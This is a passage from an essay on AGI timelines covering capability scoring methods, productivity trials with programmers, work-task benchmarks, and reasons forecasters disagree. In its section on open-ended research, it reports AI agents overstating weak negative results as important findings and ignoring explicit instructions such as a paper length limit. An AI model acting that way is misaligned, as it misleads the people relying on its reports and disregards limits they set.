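| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Ten of the 30 points GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from vision, hearing and speech, where GPT-4 had scored zero, and another 13 came from mathematics and reasoning. GPT-5 scored no higher than GPT-4 on speed, storing memories or retrieving them accurately. The memory tests check, for example, whether a model can recall a conversation from the day before or keep following a procedure it learned that week.

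The marks depend on judgement because Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples instead of providing a fixed set of questions. Two people could therefore give the same model different totals. The lack of fixed questions makes the test harder to game than an ordinary benchmark, but also harder to reproduce. The equal weights are also a choice, and the researchers accept that others would be reasonable.

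They also warn that a model's strength can mask a weakness, which they call a "capability contortion". For example, a very long context window can substitute for long-term memory, but they expect this to fail on work that requires days or weeks of accumulated experience. OpenAI's memory features for Astra are a similar workaround that worked extremely well on ARC-AGI-3, but keeping track of a puzzle for a few hundred moves is much easier than remembering what matters after six months in a job.

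The scores are badly out of date. Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses their figures. Newer models would probably do better. One of the reasoning tests that GPT-5 failed requires discovering an unstated rule from feedback, which is close to what Astra does in ARC-AGI-3. There is less reason to assume a similar improvement in long-term memory.

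In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a perfect score was unlikely within a year. A follow-up article in AI Frontiers, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, identifies vision and continual learning as the hardest remaining problems but treats the gaps as solvable. The same profile can therefore support short or long timelines, depending on how hard someone thinks continual learning will be.

### The mean and the minimum

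Adding up the scores lets a strength make up for a weakness. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a model with 90 per cent for speed and nothing for storing memories would still get nine points towards AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that a model with a total of 90 per cent on their own test would be seriously impaired if it had no long-term memory, so they recommend publishing the full profile of scores alongside the total.

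A simple example shows how misleading the average can be. Suppose a company releases a new model each year and tests four abilities.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40% | 80% | 98% |
| Writing | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Vision | 20% | 50% | 85% |
| Learning on the job | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Mean | 28% | 53% | 70% |
| Minimum | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The models' mean score has risen by an average of 21 points a year and would reach 100 per cent during 2028 if that trend continued, but their lowest score has not risen. If learning on the job stays at 2 per cent, the mean cannot exceed 75.5 per cent, however good the models become at everything else.

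The minimum can also mislead, because it leaves out progress on every score but the lowest. If the company solved the learning problem in 2027 and that score jumped to 90 per cent, the minimum would rise from 2 to 85 per cent in a year, even if the other scores stayed the same. Someone who had watched only the minimum would have had no warning, while the mean would have shown that most of the work was already done.

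Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise using the power mean, which has a setting p that controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean. As p falls, low scores count for more. The result approaches the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n scores) as p approaches 0, and is close to the lowest score when p is very negative. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. By this measure GPT-4 scores 7 per cent and GPT-5 scores 24 per cent, each less than half its ordinary mean.

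Fourati supports the lower figures by noting that they are close to the models' scores on some difficult benchmarks. GPT-5 scored between 10 and 18 per cent, depending on the version, on ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3. This is weak support because the match depends on which benchmark is chosen. Leading models scored over 75 per cent on graduate-level science questions in 2025, which would make even the ordinary mean look too low.

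The method also handles zeros poorly, because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. Fourati replaces the zero with a tiny positive number, and the result depends heavily on the number chosen. If GPT-5's score for storing memories is set at 0.0001 per cent, the geometric mean of its ten scores is about 15 per cent. If that score is set at 1 per cent, the mean is 39 per cent, though no test of memory could reliably distinguish between the two memory scores.

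Even so, the power mean shows which improvements would matter most to someone who thinks AGI needs every ability. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose to 30 per cent, its ordinary mean would rise from 57 to 60 per cent and its geometric mean from about 15 to 54 per cent.

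## Whether capable models finish real work

A model can score very well on benchmarks and still change little in the offices that buy it. Many people who expect a long wait for AGI think this is because models lack abilities that most jobs require. Many economists instead attribute it to the years companies take to reorganise their work around any new technology.

These explanations imply different timelines. If models lack an important ability, their modest effect on the economy is evidence that AGI is some way off. But we can infer little about the models from that effect if companies are merely slow, and AGI could arrive while most offices look much as they do now.

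### The argument from missing ability

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, dismisses slow adoption as "cope". His argument has five steps:

1. An AI system with the abilities of a human worker would be easier to take on than a person. It could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and a company that had found a good one could copy it instead of risking a bad hire.
2. Companies hire people all the time, so they would take on such systems quickly.
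3. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so companies would then spend trillions a year on AI.
4. Companies spend far less than that.
5. Today's models therefore don't have the abilities of a human worker.

Patel thinks the main thing models lack is the ability to learn on the job. At a dinner he describes, a biologist said part of her job was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thinks this misses why people are valuable, which is that nobody has to build a training programme for each small task in the biologist's job, and then another for the laboratory next door, which prepares its slides differently.

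Patel also treats as evidence the money laboratories pay other companies to build practice environments, where models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. Most of that money would be wasted if models were about to pick up such skills by themselves. One reply is that it's cheaper to teach a skill once, during training, than to have every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools, but thinks people underrate how much of a job is specific to one company.

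The third step is the weakest, because it assumes that AI work would cost nearly as much as human work. If competition between laboratories cut the price to 1 per cent of the human wage, models could do all the world's knowledge work and earn only hundreds of billions of dollars. The gap has also narrowed quickly. Patel wrote in December 2025 that laboratories' revenue was four orders of magnitude too low. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion a year, the $135 billion run rate that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by late summer 2026 was too low by a factor of about 220, a little over two orders of magnitude. Patel had expected models to earn hundreds of billions by 2030, so revenue is well ahead of his forecast.

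His argument is still a good reason to think that nobody has built a replacement for a typical knowledge worker. But models that fall well short of that could be far more useful than companies have made them so far.

### The argument from slow adoption

The economists' argument is about tools, not replacement workers:

1. A technology with many uses raises output a great deal only after companies reorganise their work around it.
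2. Reorganising takes years, because companies have to retrain staff, redesign their processes and find out which changes pay.
3. Most companies have barely started doing this for AI.
4. Small gains today are therefore compatible with very capable models.

Electricity is the usual example. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. According to the economic historian Paul David, many owners at first replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shaft and belts, which gained them little. The large gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order of the work.

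Computers were slow to raise productivity too. In the late 1980s the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research that followed. Robert Gordon argued that computers didn't measure up to the great inventions of the past. John Fernald and Shanthi Ramnath found that productivity growth had picked up in the 1990s, and argued that the benefits appeared in industries where companies had reorganised to use the technology.

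A useless technology would also have small effects at first, which weakens this argument. Economists cite electricity and computers because both eventually proved useful, and historians rarely write about the machines that companies rightly ignored.

The two explanations imply different outcomes for people who have already adopted AI. If slow adoption is the obstacle, gains should be large where a company has removed the barriers, and should grow with experience even if the models stay the same. If the models lack an ability, people who use them as fully as they can should keep running into the same limits. Programming is the best place to check, because programmers adopted AI early and keep detailed records of their work.

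### Trials with experienced programmers

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. According to eWeek's *Surprise*, the developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Davison, in *Does AI really make coding faster?*, reports that the developers expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. But they took 19 per cent longer when they could use it.

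This result is now history, because the models are far behind those on sale today. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with the latest tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) compares the results:

| Developers | Effect of AI on time taken | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same people in the second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
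| 47 new recruits in the second trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the new figures unreliable and thinks the true gains were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two.

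A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers leave out a few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 5 per cent of the time on eight of them and 90 per cent on the other two, which cuts the total from 100 hours to 78, a saving of 22 per cent. If the developer submits only the first eight tasks, even a perfectly run trial will find a saving of just 5 per cent.

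Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people's impressions, which were wrong by about 40 percentage points in the first trial. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had helped them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording (METR, 2026). Part of the difference may come from low-value work that people take on once AI makes it easy, as Kwa argued about code.

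METR had reason to doubt even the lower figures. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be over-represented.

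### A company that set out to double its output

One software company removed many of the usual barriers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI, and the company paid for coding tools without limiting their use. It measured productivity by counting merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that have been submitted for review and added to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

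The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Other things also changed at the company, so He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after they started using AI with how it changed among co-workers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 per cent. Two other methods, which compare each developer only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave estimates of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither of which was significant at the 5 per cent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

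The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The additional pull requests were more often new features and bug fixes than routine maintenance. Longer hours account for at most a fifth of the gain.

The gain grew with experience, as the slow-adoption argument predicts. Output was about 50 per cent higher three months after a developer started using AI, and about twice as high after nine months. But the models also improved during the study, as Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and the company's records don't show which model each developer used.

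He and his colleagues tried to separate the two effects by looking for a jump in output after each release. To test the method, they added a made-up release in August 2025, when no new model had come out. The jump after the made-up release was as large as the jumps after the real ones, so the method couldn't distinguish better models from growing use. The study is good evidence that programmers gained from AI, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning to use it.

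AI raised developers' output by 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12 per cent in older ones, and the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. The gain may be smaller in old code because such code depends on decisions nobody wrote down, the kind of local knowledge Patel thinks models can't pick up. But the newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not be the cause.

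The company also had to change how it checked code. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. People reviewed 68 per cent of them, down from 89 per cent, while AI reviewed 84 per cent, up from about 19 per cent. Developers didn't have to reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is mildly reassuring, but this measure would miss security holes and code that is hard to maintain.

### More code, few more releases

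A pull request is still several steps away from a product in use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It covered three generations of AI tools between 2022 and 2026: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work on assigned tasks alone. It compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI.

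The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three kinds of tool.

| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the work that people still do at each stage, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and this human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version with a single stage and equal weights shows how strong the limit is. If X is the amount of code and H is the human effort spent on checking and releasing it, output is:

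Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25, and 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. If X, the amount of code, and H, the amount people can check and release, both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26 per cent, which is about the most that additional code alone can achieve. If AI also doubled what people could check and release, output would double.

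A small effect on releases today is therefore poor evidence that the effect will stay small. It also fits both explanations. People may review code because their company hasn't changed its procedures, or because they have learned that the models make mistakes. The company that He and colleagues studied moved much of its code review to AI within a year, which suggests that habit caused at least some of the bottleneck.

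Demirer and colleagues also examined whether new applications attracted more users. The number of new applications rose sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, more slowly in Google Play, and very little on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The additional applications may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The study leaves out most software that companies write for themselves, where AI may have been more useful. It also appeared in May 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and the other models of that summer and autumn. Those models' code may need less checking, but to overturn the result, the models would have to reduce the work in the later stages, not just write more code.

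### What executives report

Outside software, most of the evidence on returns comes from surveys of managers. Baslandze and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 financial executives between November 2025 and January 2026. The executives thought AI had raised labour productivity at their firms by an average of 1.8 per cent in 2025. The effects they reported on revenue and staff numbers implied smaller gains, of about 0.8 per cent in finance and other high-skill services and 0.4 per cent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services.

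Baslandze and colleagues think the perceived gains are larger mainly because revenue takes time to follow. That is plausible, since a better service may not win customers until the next year. But METR's first trial suggests that executives, like programmers, may overestimate how much AI helps them.

More than 40 per cent of the firms surveyed had not invested in AI in 2025, and their reasons support both sides of the dispute. Forty-two per cent thought the technology was too immature, and 36 per cent said their staff were not trained to use it. The survey took place when Claude Opus 4.5 was new, so fewer executives may now hold the first view.

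Slow adoption is hard to dismiss as an explanation because the typical firm spends little on AI. The median firm had 118 employees and expected to invest $35,000 in AI in 2026, or very roughly $300 per employee. By April 2026, the software company in He and colleagues' study was spending $856 per developer per month on Claude Code alone, more than 30 times that rate. Programmers are unusually heavy users, and a firm that doubts the technology has good reason to spend little on it. Still, spending $300 per employee is unlikely to transform a business, however capable the models are.

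### Single deliverables and whole projects

To measure capability separately from adoption, researchers can give a model a job and judge what it produces. Two such tests published in autumn 2025 gave very different results.

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal document or preparing a spreadsheet. The model receives a request and any files it needs, and experienced professionals compare its work with a human expert's without being told which is which. The best model tested at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert on just under 48 per cent of tasks.

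The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects, including animations, architectural designs and video games. Assessors decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. At launch, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5 per cent of the projects to that standard.

The gap exists partly because a freelance project often has several parts, which all have to work and fit together. If a project needed five files and a model had an independent 48 per cent chance of getting each one right, it would finish 2.5 per cent of such projects. The match with the real score is a coincidence, but the calculation shows that the two results need not conflict. The freelance projects also include much more design, audio and video, where the models of 2025 were weaker than at writing and spreadsheets. And in a GDPval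 task, someone has already made most of the important decisions by turning part of a job into a clear request with the right files attached.

The launch scores are too old to show what current models can do. OpenAI reported a GDPval score of 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and several generations of models have followed. The difference between the tests will probably stay relevant for longer than the scores. Employers can use a model that does well on GDPval to produce a document, but to stop supervising the work they need one that does well on whole projects.

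### Shops, cafés and events

Neither test includes a customer who changes her mind or a supplier who delivers late. Wiblin describes several attempts to measure how models handle such messy work: simulated vending machines, an "AI Village" in which agents organise live events, and a real café and shop whose AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He calls these experiments odd but thinks they are still the best measures of the gap between clean and messy work.

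In Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs published in February 2025, an agent has to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee over many months of simulated trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with more money on average than the person who tried it. But every model had some runs that collapsed, for example because the agent forgot an order or assumed a delivery had arrived when it hadn't. An owner couldn't leave a business to an agent that occasionally loses track of it, even if the agent does well on average.

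Anthropic then let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small real shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it sold some goods below cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and lost money. Both experiments used models from early 2025, and newer ones should make fewer of these mistakes.

Even if an AI-run shop made a profit, it would be hard to tell why. Customers may come out of curiosity about the AI, its developers may step in when something goes wrong, or the shop may be on a busy street. A simulator can repeat the same conditions hundreds of times, but its customers behave only as its designers imagined. The most informative test of whether AI can manage a shop would randomly assign AI or human managers to many ordinary shops and compare the results.

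### Large jobs with and without a clear answer

Models can finish some very large jobs. AI agents ported Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, to the programming language Rust in 11 days. This is evidence against versions of the missing-ability argument that say models can only do small, isolated tasks. But translating software suits models unusually well, because the old version already defines most of what the new one should do. Karpathy also found that models were well suited to this work when he moved part of nanochat into Rust.

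In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The agent had to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agent's papers.

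The agents did all the engineering without human help, and their initial ideas closely resembled the human researchers'. But the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of two and one out of six. The agents had tested their ideas on small datasets they invented or selected by hand, and presented weak negative results as important findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction again. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

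The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and those reviewers found many of the problems that the human authors later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings instead of designing a better experiment. They also ignored explicit instructions, including a strict limit on the paper's length.

A rejection from NeurIPS is usually weak evidence against a paper. When the conference repeated its review process with a second committee, about half the accepted papers would have been rejected the second time. The scores in this study are more informative because they were very low and the reviewers knew the questions unusually well. But the sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach.

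Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and found nearly all the same failures. This makes it less likely that the original agent software caused them.

The experiment is the clearest evidence here that the models lack ability, because slow adoption can't explain the result. The agents had money, time, computing power and the freedom to direct their own work, and no colleagues had to change their habits. They lacked the judgement to see that their work wasn't good enough and to start again. This gap is narrower than the one Patel describes, since an agent could in principle develop better research judgement without learning on the job as an employee does. The study doesn't show how long the gap will take to close.

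Kirgis and colleagues plan to run more papers with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, but even newer models are already on sale. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November, is the closest available check on stronger systems. According to The Indian Express, the unreleased models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration finished training between July and October, which makes them newer than any Kirgis and colleagues tested. METR concluded that AI still can't make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a summary by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat. Anthropic's researchers have strong reasons to adopt the models quickly and are among the most skilled at using them, so slow adoption probably doesn't explain that limit either.

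## Why the groups come to different views

People who have read the same benchmark scores and trials still give dates for AGI that are decades apart. Some critics say that people believe whatever benefits them financially. Others point out that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it or fund it, that some people have seen evidence others haven't, or that those who know little about AI are easily impressed. Investors as a group may also only seem to expect AGI unusually soon, because the most optimistic buyers set the prices.

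These explanations could all be true at once. The best tests are cases where two of them lead to different predictions. For example, shares in a laboratory and access to its unreleased models usually go together, but some people have only one, and their views can help separate the effect of financial interest from that of inside information.

| Group | Gains if the laboratory's value rises | Sees unreleased models |
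|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff with shares | Yes | Yes |
| Outside reviewers without shares | No | Yes |
| Outside shareholders | Yes | No |
| Academics without shares | No | No |

If money explained everything, the outside reviewers would agree with the academics. If access explained everything, they would agree with the laboratory staff.

Forecasts differ little between whole professions, so these explanations have little to account for at that level. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three surveys of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which then had 339 experts. Computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists gave similar forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of these groups, 32 showed statistically significant differences, and chance alone would produce about 20. The panel differed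 much more from the heads of frontier laboratories, who were predicting human-level or superhuman AI by dates ranging from 2026 to 2029.

This comparison could have missed a difference between laboratory staff and everyone else, because only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Even if all 20 had given higher forecasts than the other 56, the industry median would have risen only to about the 68th percentile of those 56 forecasts.

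### Incentives

Venture capital rewards large claims. Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies and wants to triple its money. If 19 fail completely, the last has to return 60 times what the fund put in. A founder who can credibly promise to double the fund's money is of little use to it, so the founders who raise the most tend to be those who make the largest claims. This can happen without anyone lying, because the funds may pass over founders with modest expectations.

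AI lab employees who own shares in their company get richer when outsiders believe that AGI is close. Academics have different interests. Few can afford to train a frontier model, and if making language models larger is enough to reach AGI, some will have spent their careers on the wrong method.

Critics of the laboratories often call AGI a fundraising story. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a milder version from *The Economist*, that some of the grandest claims "may be made with at least one eye on marketing". Hanna and Bender go much further, arguing that the term is vague enough to let executives avoid accountability while they collect billions in private investment and public money. In their view, "AGI" is meant to inspire the awe that "AI" did before marketers overused it, and promises of AGI have helped to justify limits on regulation.

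*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) suggests how such promises could keep attracting investment for years. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints its buyers, but nobody can check a promise to transform civilisation at some unknown date. The promises are also vague, so each investor can imagine a different use for the technology, and a company can change its plans without admitting failure. The paper is theoretical and relies on public statements by people who promote AGI, so it explains how false promises could survive but does not show that these promises are false.

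Its account fits some of the evidence. Brockman called AGI a "spiritual concept" in the same month he said "I think we're there". But OpenAI has set a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is close and specific enough that the public could see if the company missed it. If laboratories only wanted to keep investors hopeful, they would do better to avoid such dates.

A more direct test would compare laboratory researchers who own shares with those who don't. If incentives were the whole explanation, researchers without shares should hold similar views to academics. Nobody seems to have published such a survey, but there is some indirect evidence.

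METR's reviewers come closest to the second row of the table. They saw Anthropic's private data and concluded that the pace of its progress had roughly doubled and might increase further. They were at least as worried as Anthropic was in public, which is hard to explain by a wish to raise Anthropic's share price. Their estimate was also far more cautious than that of Anthropic's staff, who rated themselves about 12 times as productive with AI. Part of that difference may come from the staff's shares or enthusiasm, although the two figures measure different things.

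Some people who expect AGI soon don't work for a laboratory, including many of the volunteers on Metaculus. Others make money from AI but expect a longer wait. Ege Erdil's company sells training environments to AI developers, yet his median date for full automation is 2040. A critic could reply that Erdil benefits from a long wait because developers will need his product for longer. But if critics can attribute a founder's early date to wanting investment and a late date to wanting customers, incentives can explain any forecast and can't be used to predict which one he will make.

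Incentives should affect what people want at least as much as what they predict. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI professionals on when, if ever, people should build AGI. There was little consensus within or between academics, industry staff and safety researchers, although the safety researchers mostly preferred to wait. The survey gives no sign that employers' interests determine their staff's opinions, but it had only about 18 respondents from industry and could easily have missed a moderate difference.

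### Selection

People choose their jobs partly according to what they already believe. Suppose 20 per cent of AI researchers expect AGI within ten years, and that these researchers are four times as likely as the others to join a frontier laboratory. Half of the laboratory's staff will then expect AGI within ten years:

(0.2 × 4) / (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.5

The laboratory would look far more optimistic than the rest of the field even if none of its staff owned shares or had changed their minds after joining.

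This explanation has some historical support, because some of today's optimists clearly held their beliefs before those beliefs were profitable. The researchers who first took up the term "AGI" did so when most of their colleagues had given up on thinking machines, so they are unlikely to have been motivated by money. In 2012 Müller and Bostrom polled attendees at AGI conferences in Oxford, and described them as committed to the view that AI research should return to general intelligence.

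Investors also self-select. Leopold Aschenbrenner published his forecast and then started a fund based on it, and people who found the forecast absurd presumably invested elsewhere. When AI shares rise, this effect grows stronger because early buyers have more money to invest, so their opinions count for more in the market even if the number of optimists stays the same.

Forecasting surveys have the same selection problem. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* warns that Metaculus seems to attract people who are unusually interested in AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes 421 forecasters whom the organisers recruited mainly through an AI newsletter and posts on X. Recruiting this way is likely to miss people who don't take the subject seriously. The forecasters were mostly junior, and tended to have fairly short timelines and to see a high risk of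 an AI catastrophe.

Selection also affects METR's reviewers, since people who expect little from AI rarely take jobs measuring its dangers. Their agreement with laboratory staff could therefore come partly from views they held before they took the job rather than from what they saw in it.

Researchers could separate selection from the other explanations by asking new recruits when they expect general intelligence, once before their first day and again a year later. If recruits started with the same dates as other graduates and then moved towards their colleagues' dates, selection would explain little. Andrej Karpathy joined Anthropic after changing his mind about coding agents, which fits selection, but he is only one person.

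### Access to information

Each group also learns about AI from a different sample of its results. Investors often see demonstrations, for which the presenter can choose the best attempt. A model that succeeds at a task 40 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.6⁵), so a presenter who tries five times will usually have a success to show.

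A product builder has the opposite problem, because customers write in when something breaks. If a model handles 10,000 requests a day and gets 97 per cent right, she has up to 300 failures to deal with. If a better model gets 99 per cent right, she still has up to 100. She knows failures have fallen by two thirds, but she spends her day on the ones that are left. She and the investor could describe the same product honestly and leave opposite impressions.

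Laboratory staff know what the next models can do, which should make their short-term forecasts better than other people's. Events since 2025 suggest that outsiders have underestimated AI progress. That year, the median expert on Murphy and colleagues' panel expected AI to score 75 per cent on the first three tiers of FrontierMath by 2030. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved the harder fourth tier.

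A published result nearly reached another of the panel's forecasts while the survey was still open. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. The best result at the start was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so more than four fifths of the expected rise had already happened. METR had tested an early version of that model in March, so Anthropic and METR knew roughly what it could do before the panel began to answer.

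If private information were the main cause of the gap, outsiders should move towards the laboratories' view as models become public. They have moved only slightly. In summer 2025, the institute asked the same panel to rate how much AI would matter by 2040 on Nate Silver's ten-level scale. Nine months later, the experts' average answer had risen by 0.20 of a level and the superforecasters' by 0.39.

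*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) follows individual forecasters who have published several dates for AGI. In 2025 only one of them, Benjamin Todd, moved his date earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. These forecasters' financial interests can't have reversed at the start of the year, so incentives alone are unlikely to explain the changes. New evidence about the models is a more plausible cause, but many of these people read one another's work, and a few influential posts could have persuaded them all.

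A head start of a few months also can't directly explain a gap of 20 years. Suppose a laboratory's best unreleased model is six months ahead of anything on sale. An academic who knows this can shift the public trend forward by six months, which should make her forecast about six months earlier. Private information would justify a much earlier date only if it showed something that the public trend doesn't, such as an acceleration. METR reported such an acceleration, so its redacted evidence matters a great deal to the dispute.

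### Familiarity with AI

Some people suspect that investors are impressed by AI because they don't understand it. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) seems to support this. In seven studies, people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it.

In one study, 234 students took a 25-question test about AI, then rated how much they would rely on a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (handing in its work unchanged). Each additional correct answer was associated with a rating 0.05 points lower, or about half a point for ten more correct answers. Knowledge of AI accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in their ratings.

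The researchers' explanation is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works, and that this awe makes them want to use it. If so, the effect should disappear for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities. In another study, 1,006 people said whether they would prefer a person or an AI to make the key decision in each of ten tasks. Those who knew less about AI were keener on it for tasks such as writing an opinionated editorial, but less keen for tasks such as checking facts for a news outlet.

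This doesn't carry over well to the dispute about AGI. Tully and colleagues studied students, online participants and survey data from 27 countries, not professional investors. More importantly, they measured willingness to use AI, not beliefs about its future. When they asked 1,000 people how capable AI was, those who knew less about AI rated it as less capable. If the same were true of investors, the least knowledgeable should give later dates for AGI.

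Forecasts also suggest that people who know AI models better tend to expect more from them. The median member of the public in Murphy and colleagues' surveys expected AI to assist with 10 per cent of American working hours in 2030, compared with 18 per cent for the median expert. Anthropic's staff, who know the models very well, expect more than either group. Even enthusiastic investors can have long timelines. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* cites a Wall Street analyst, described as being at the optimistic end, who thinks a general-purpose household robot is about a decade away.

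Awe could still affect an investment pitch, especially one where a machine jokes or consoles somebody. The studies also found that experienced managers can misjudge how people respond to AI. When researchers asked 36 executives at a large European insurance company, all of them said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to quiz fund managers on AI and ask when they expect AGI. The explanation would fail if the lowest scorers gave the same dates as the rest, or later ones.

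### Prices that reflect the optimists

In 1977 the economist Edward Miller described how a share price can reflect optimism even when most investors aren't optimistic. When people disagree about what a company is worth, those who value it most buy the shares. Doubters can push the price down only by borrowing shares and selling them short. If short selling is difficult, doubters can only stay away, and the price reflects the opinions of the people who bought.

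The prices of private AI companies can be especially slow to reflect investors' doubts. Doubters usually can't sell the shares short because there are none to borrow, and owners often need the company's permission to sell. Without public trading, the price set in a funding round can also stand for months while doubts grow.

Suppose ten investors agree that a private company will be worth $1,000 billion if it builds AGI and $100 billion if it doesn't. They disagree only about how likely it is to build AGI.

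| Investors | Chance of AGI | Value each puts on the company |
|---|---|---|
| One | 60% | $640 billion |
| One | 40% | $460 billion |
| One | 30% | $370 billion |
| One | 20% | $280 billion |
| One | 15% | $235 billion |
| Two | 10% | $190 billion |
| Three | 5% | $145 billion |

The company sells two equal blocks of shares, and each investor can afford one. The highest valuation at which both blocks will sell is $460 billion, which only the two most optimistic investors will pay. That valuation implies a 40 per cent chance of AGI, but the investors' average estimate is 20 per cent and their median is 12.5 per cent.

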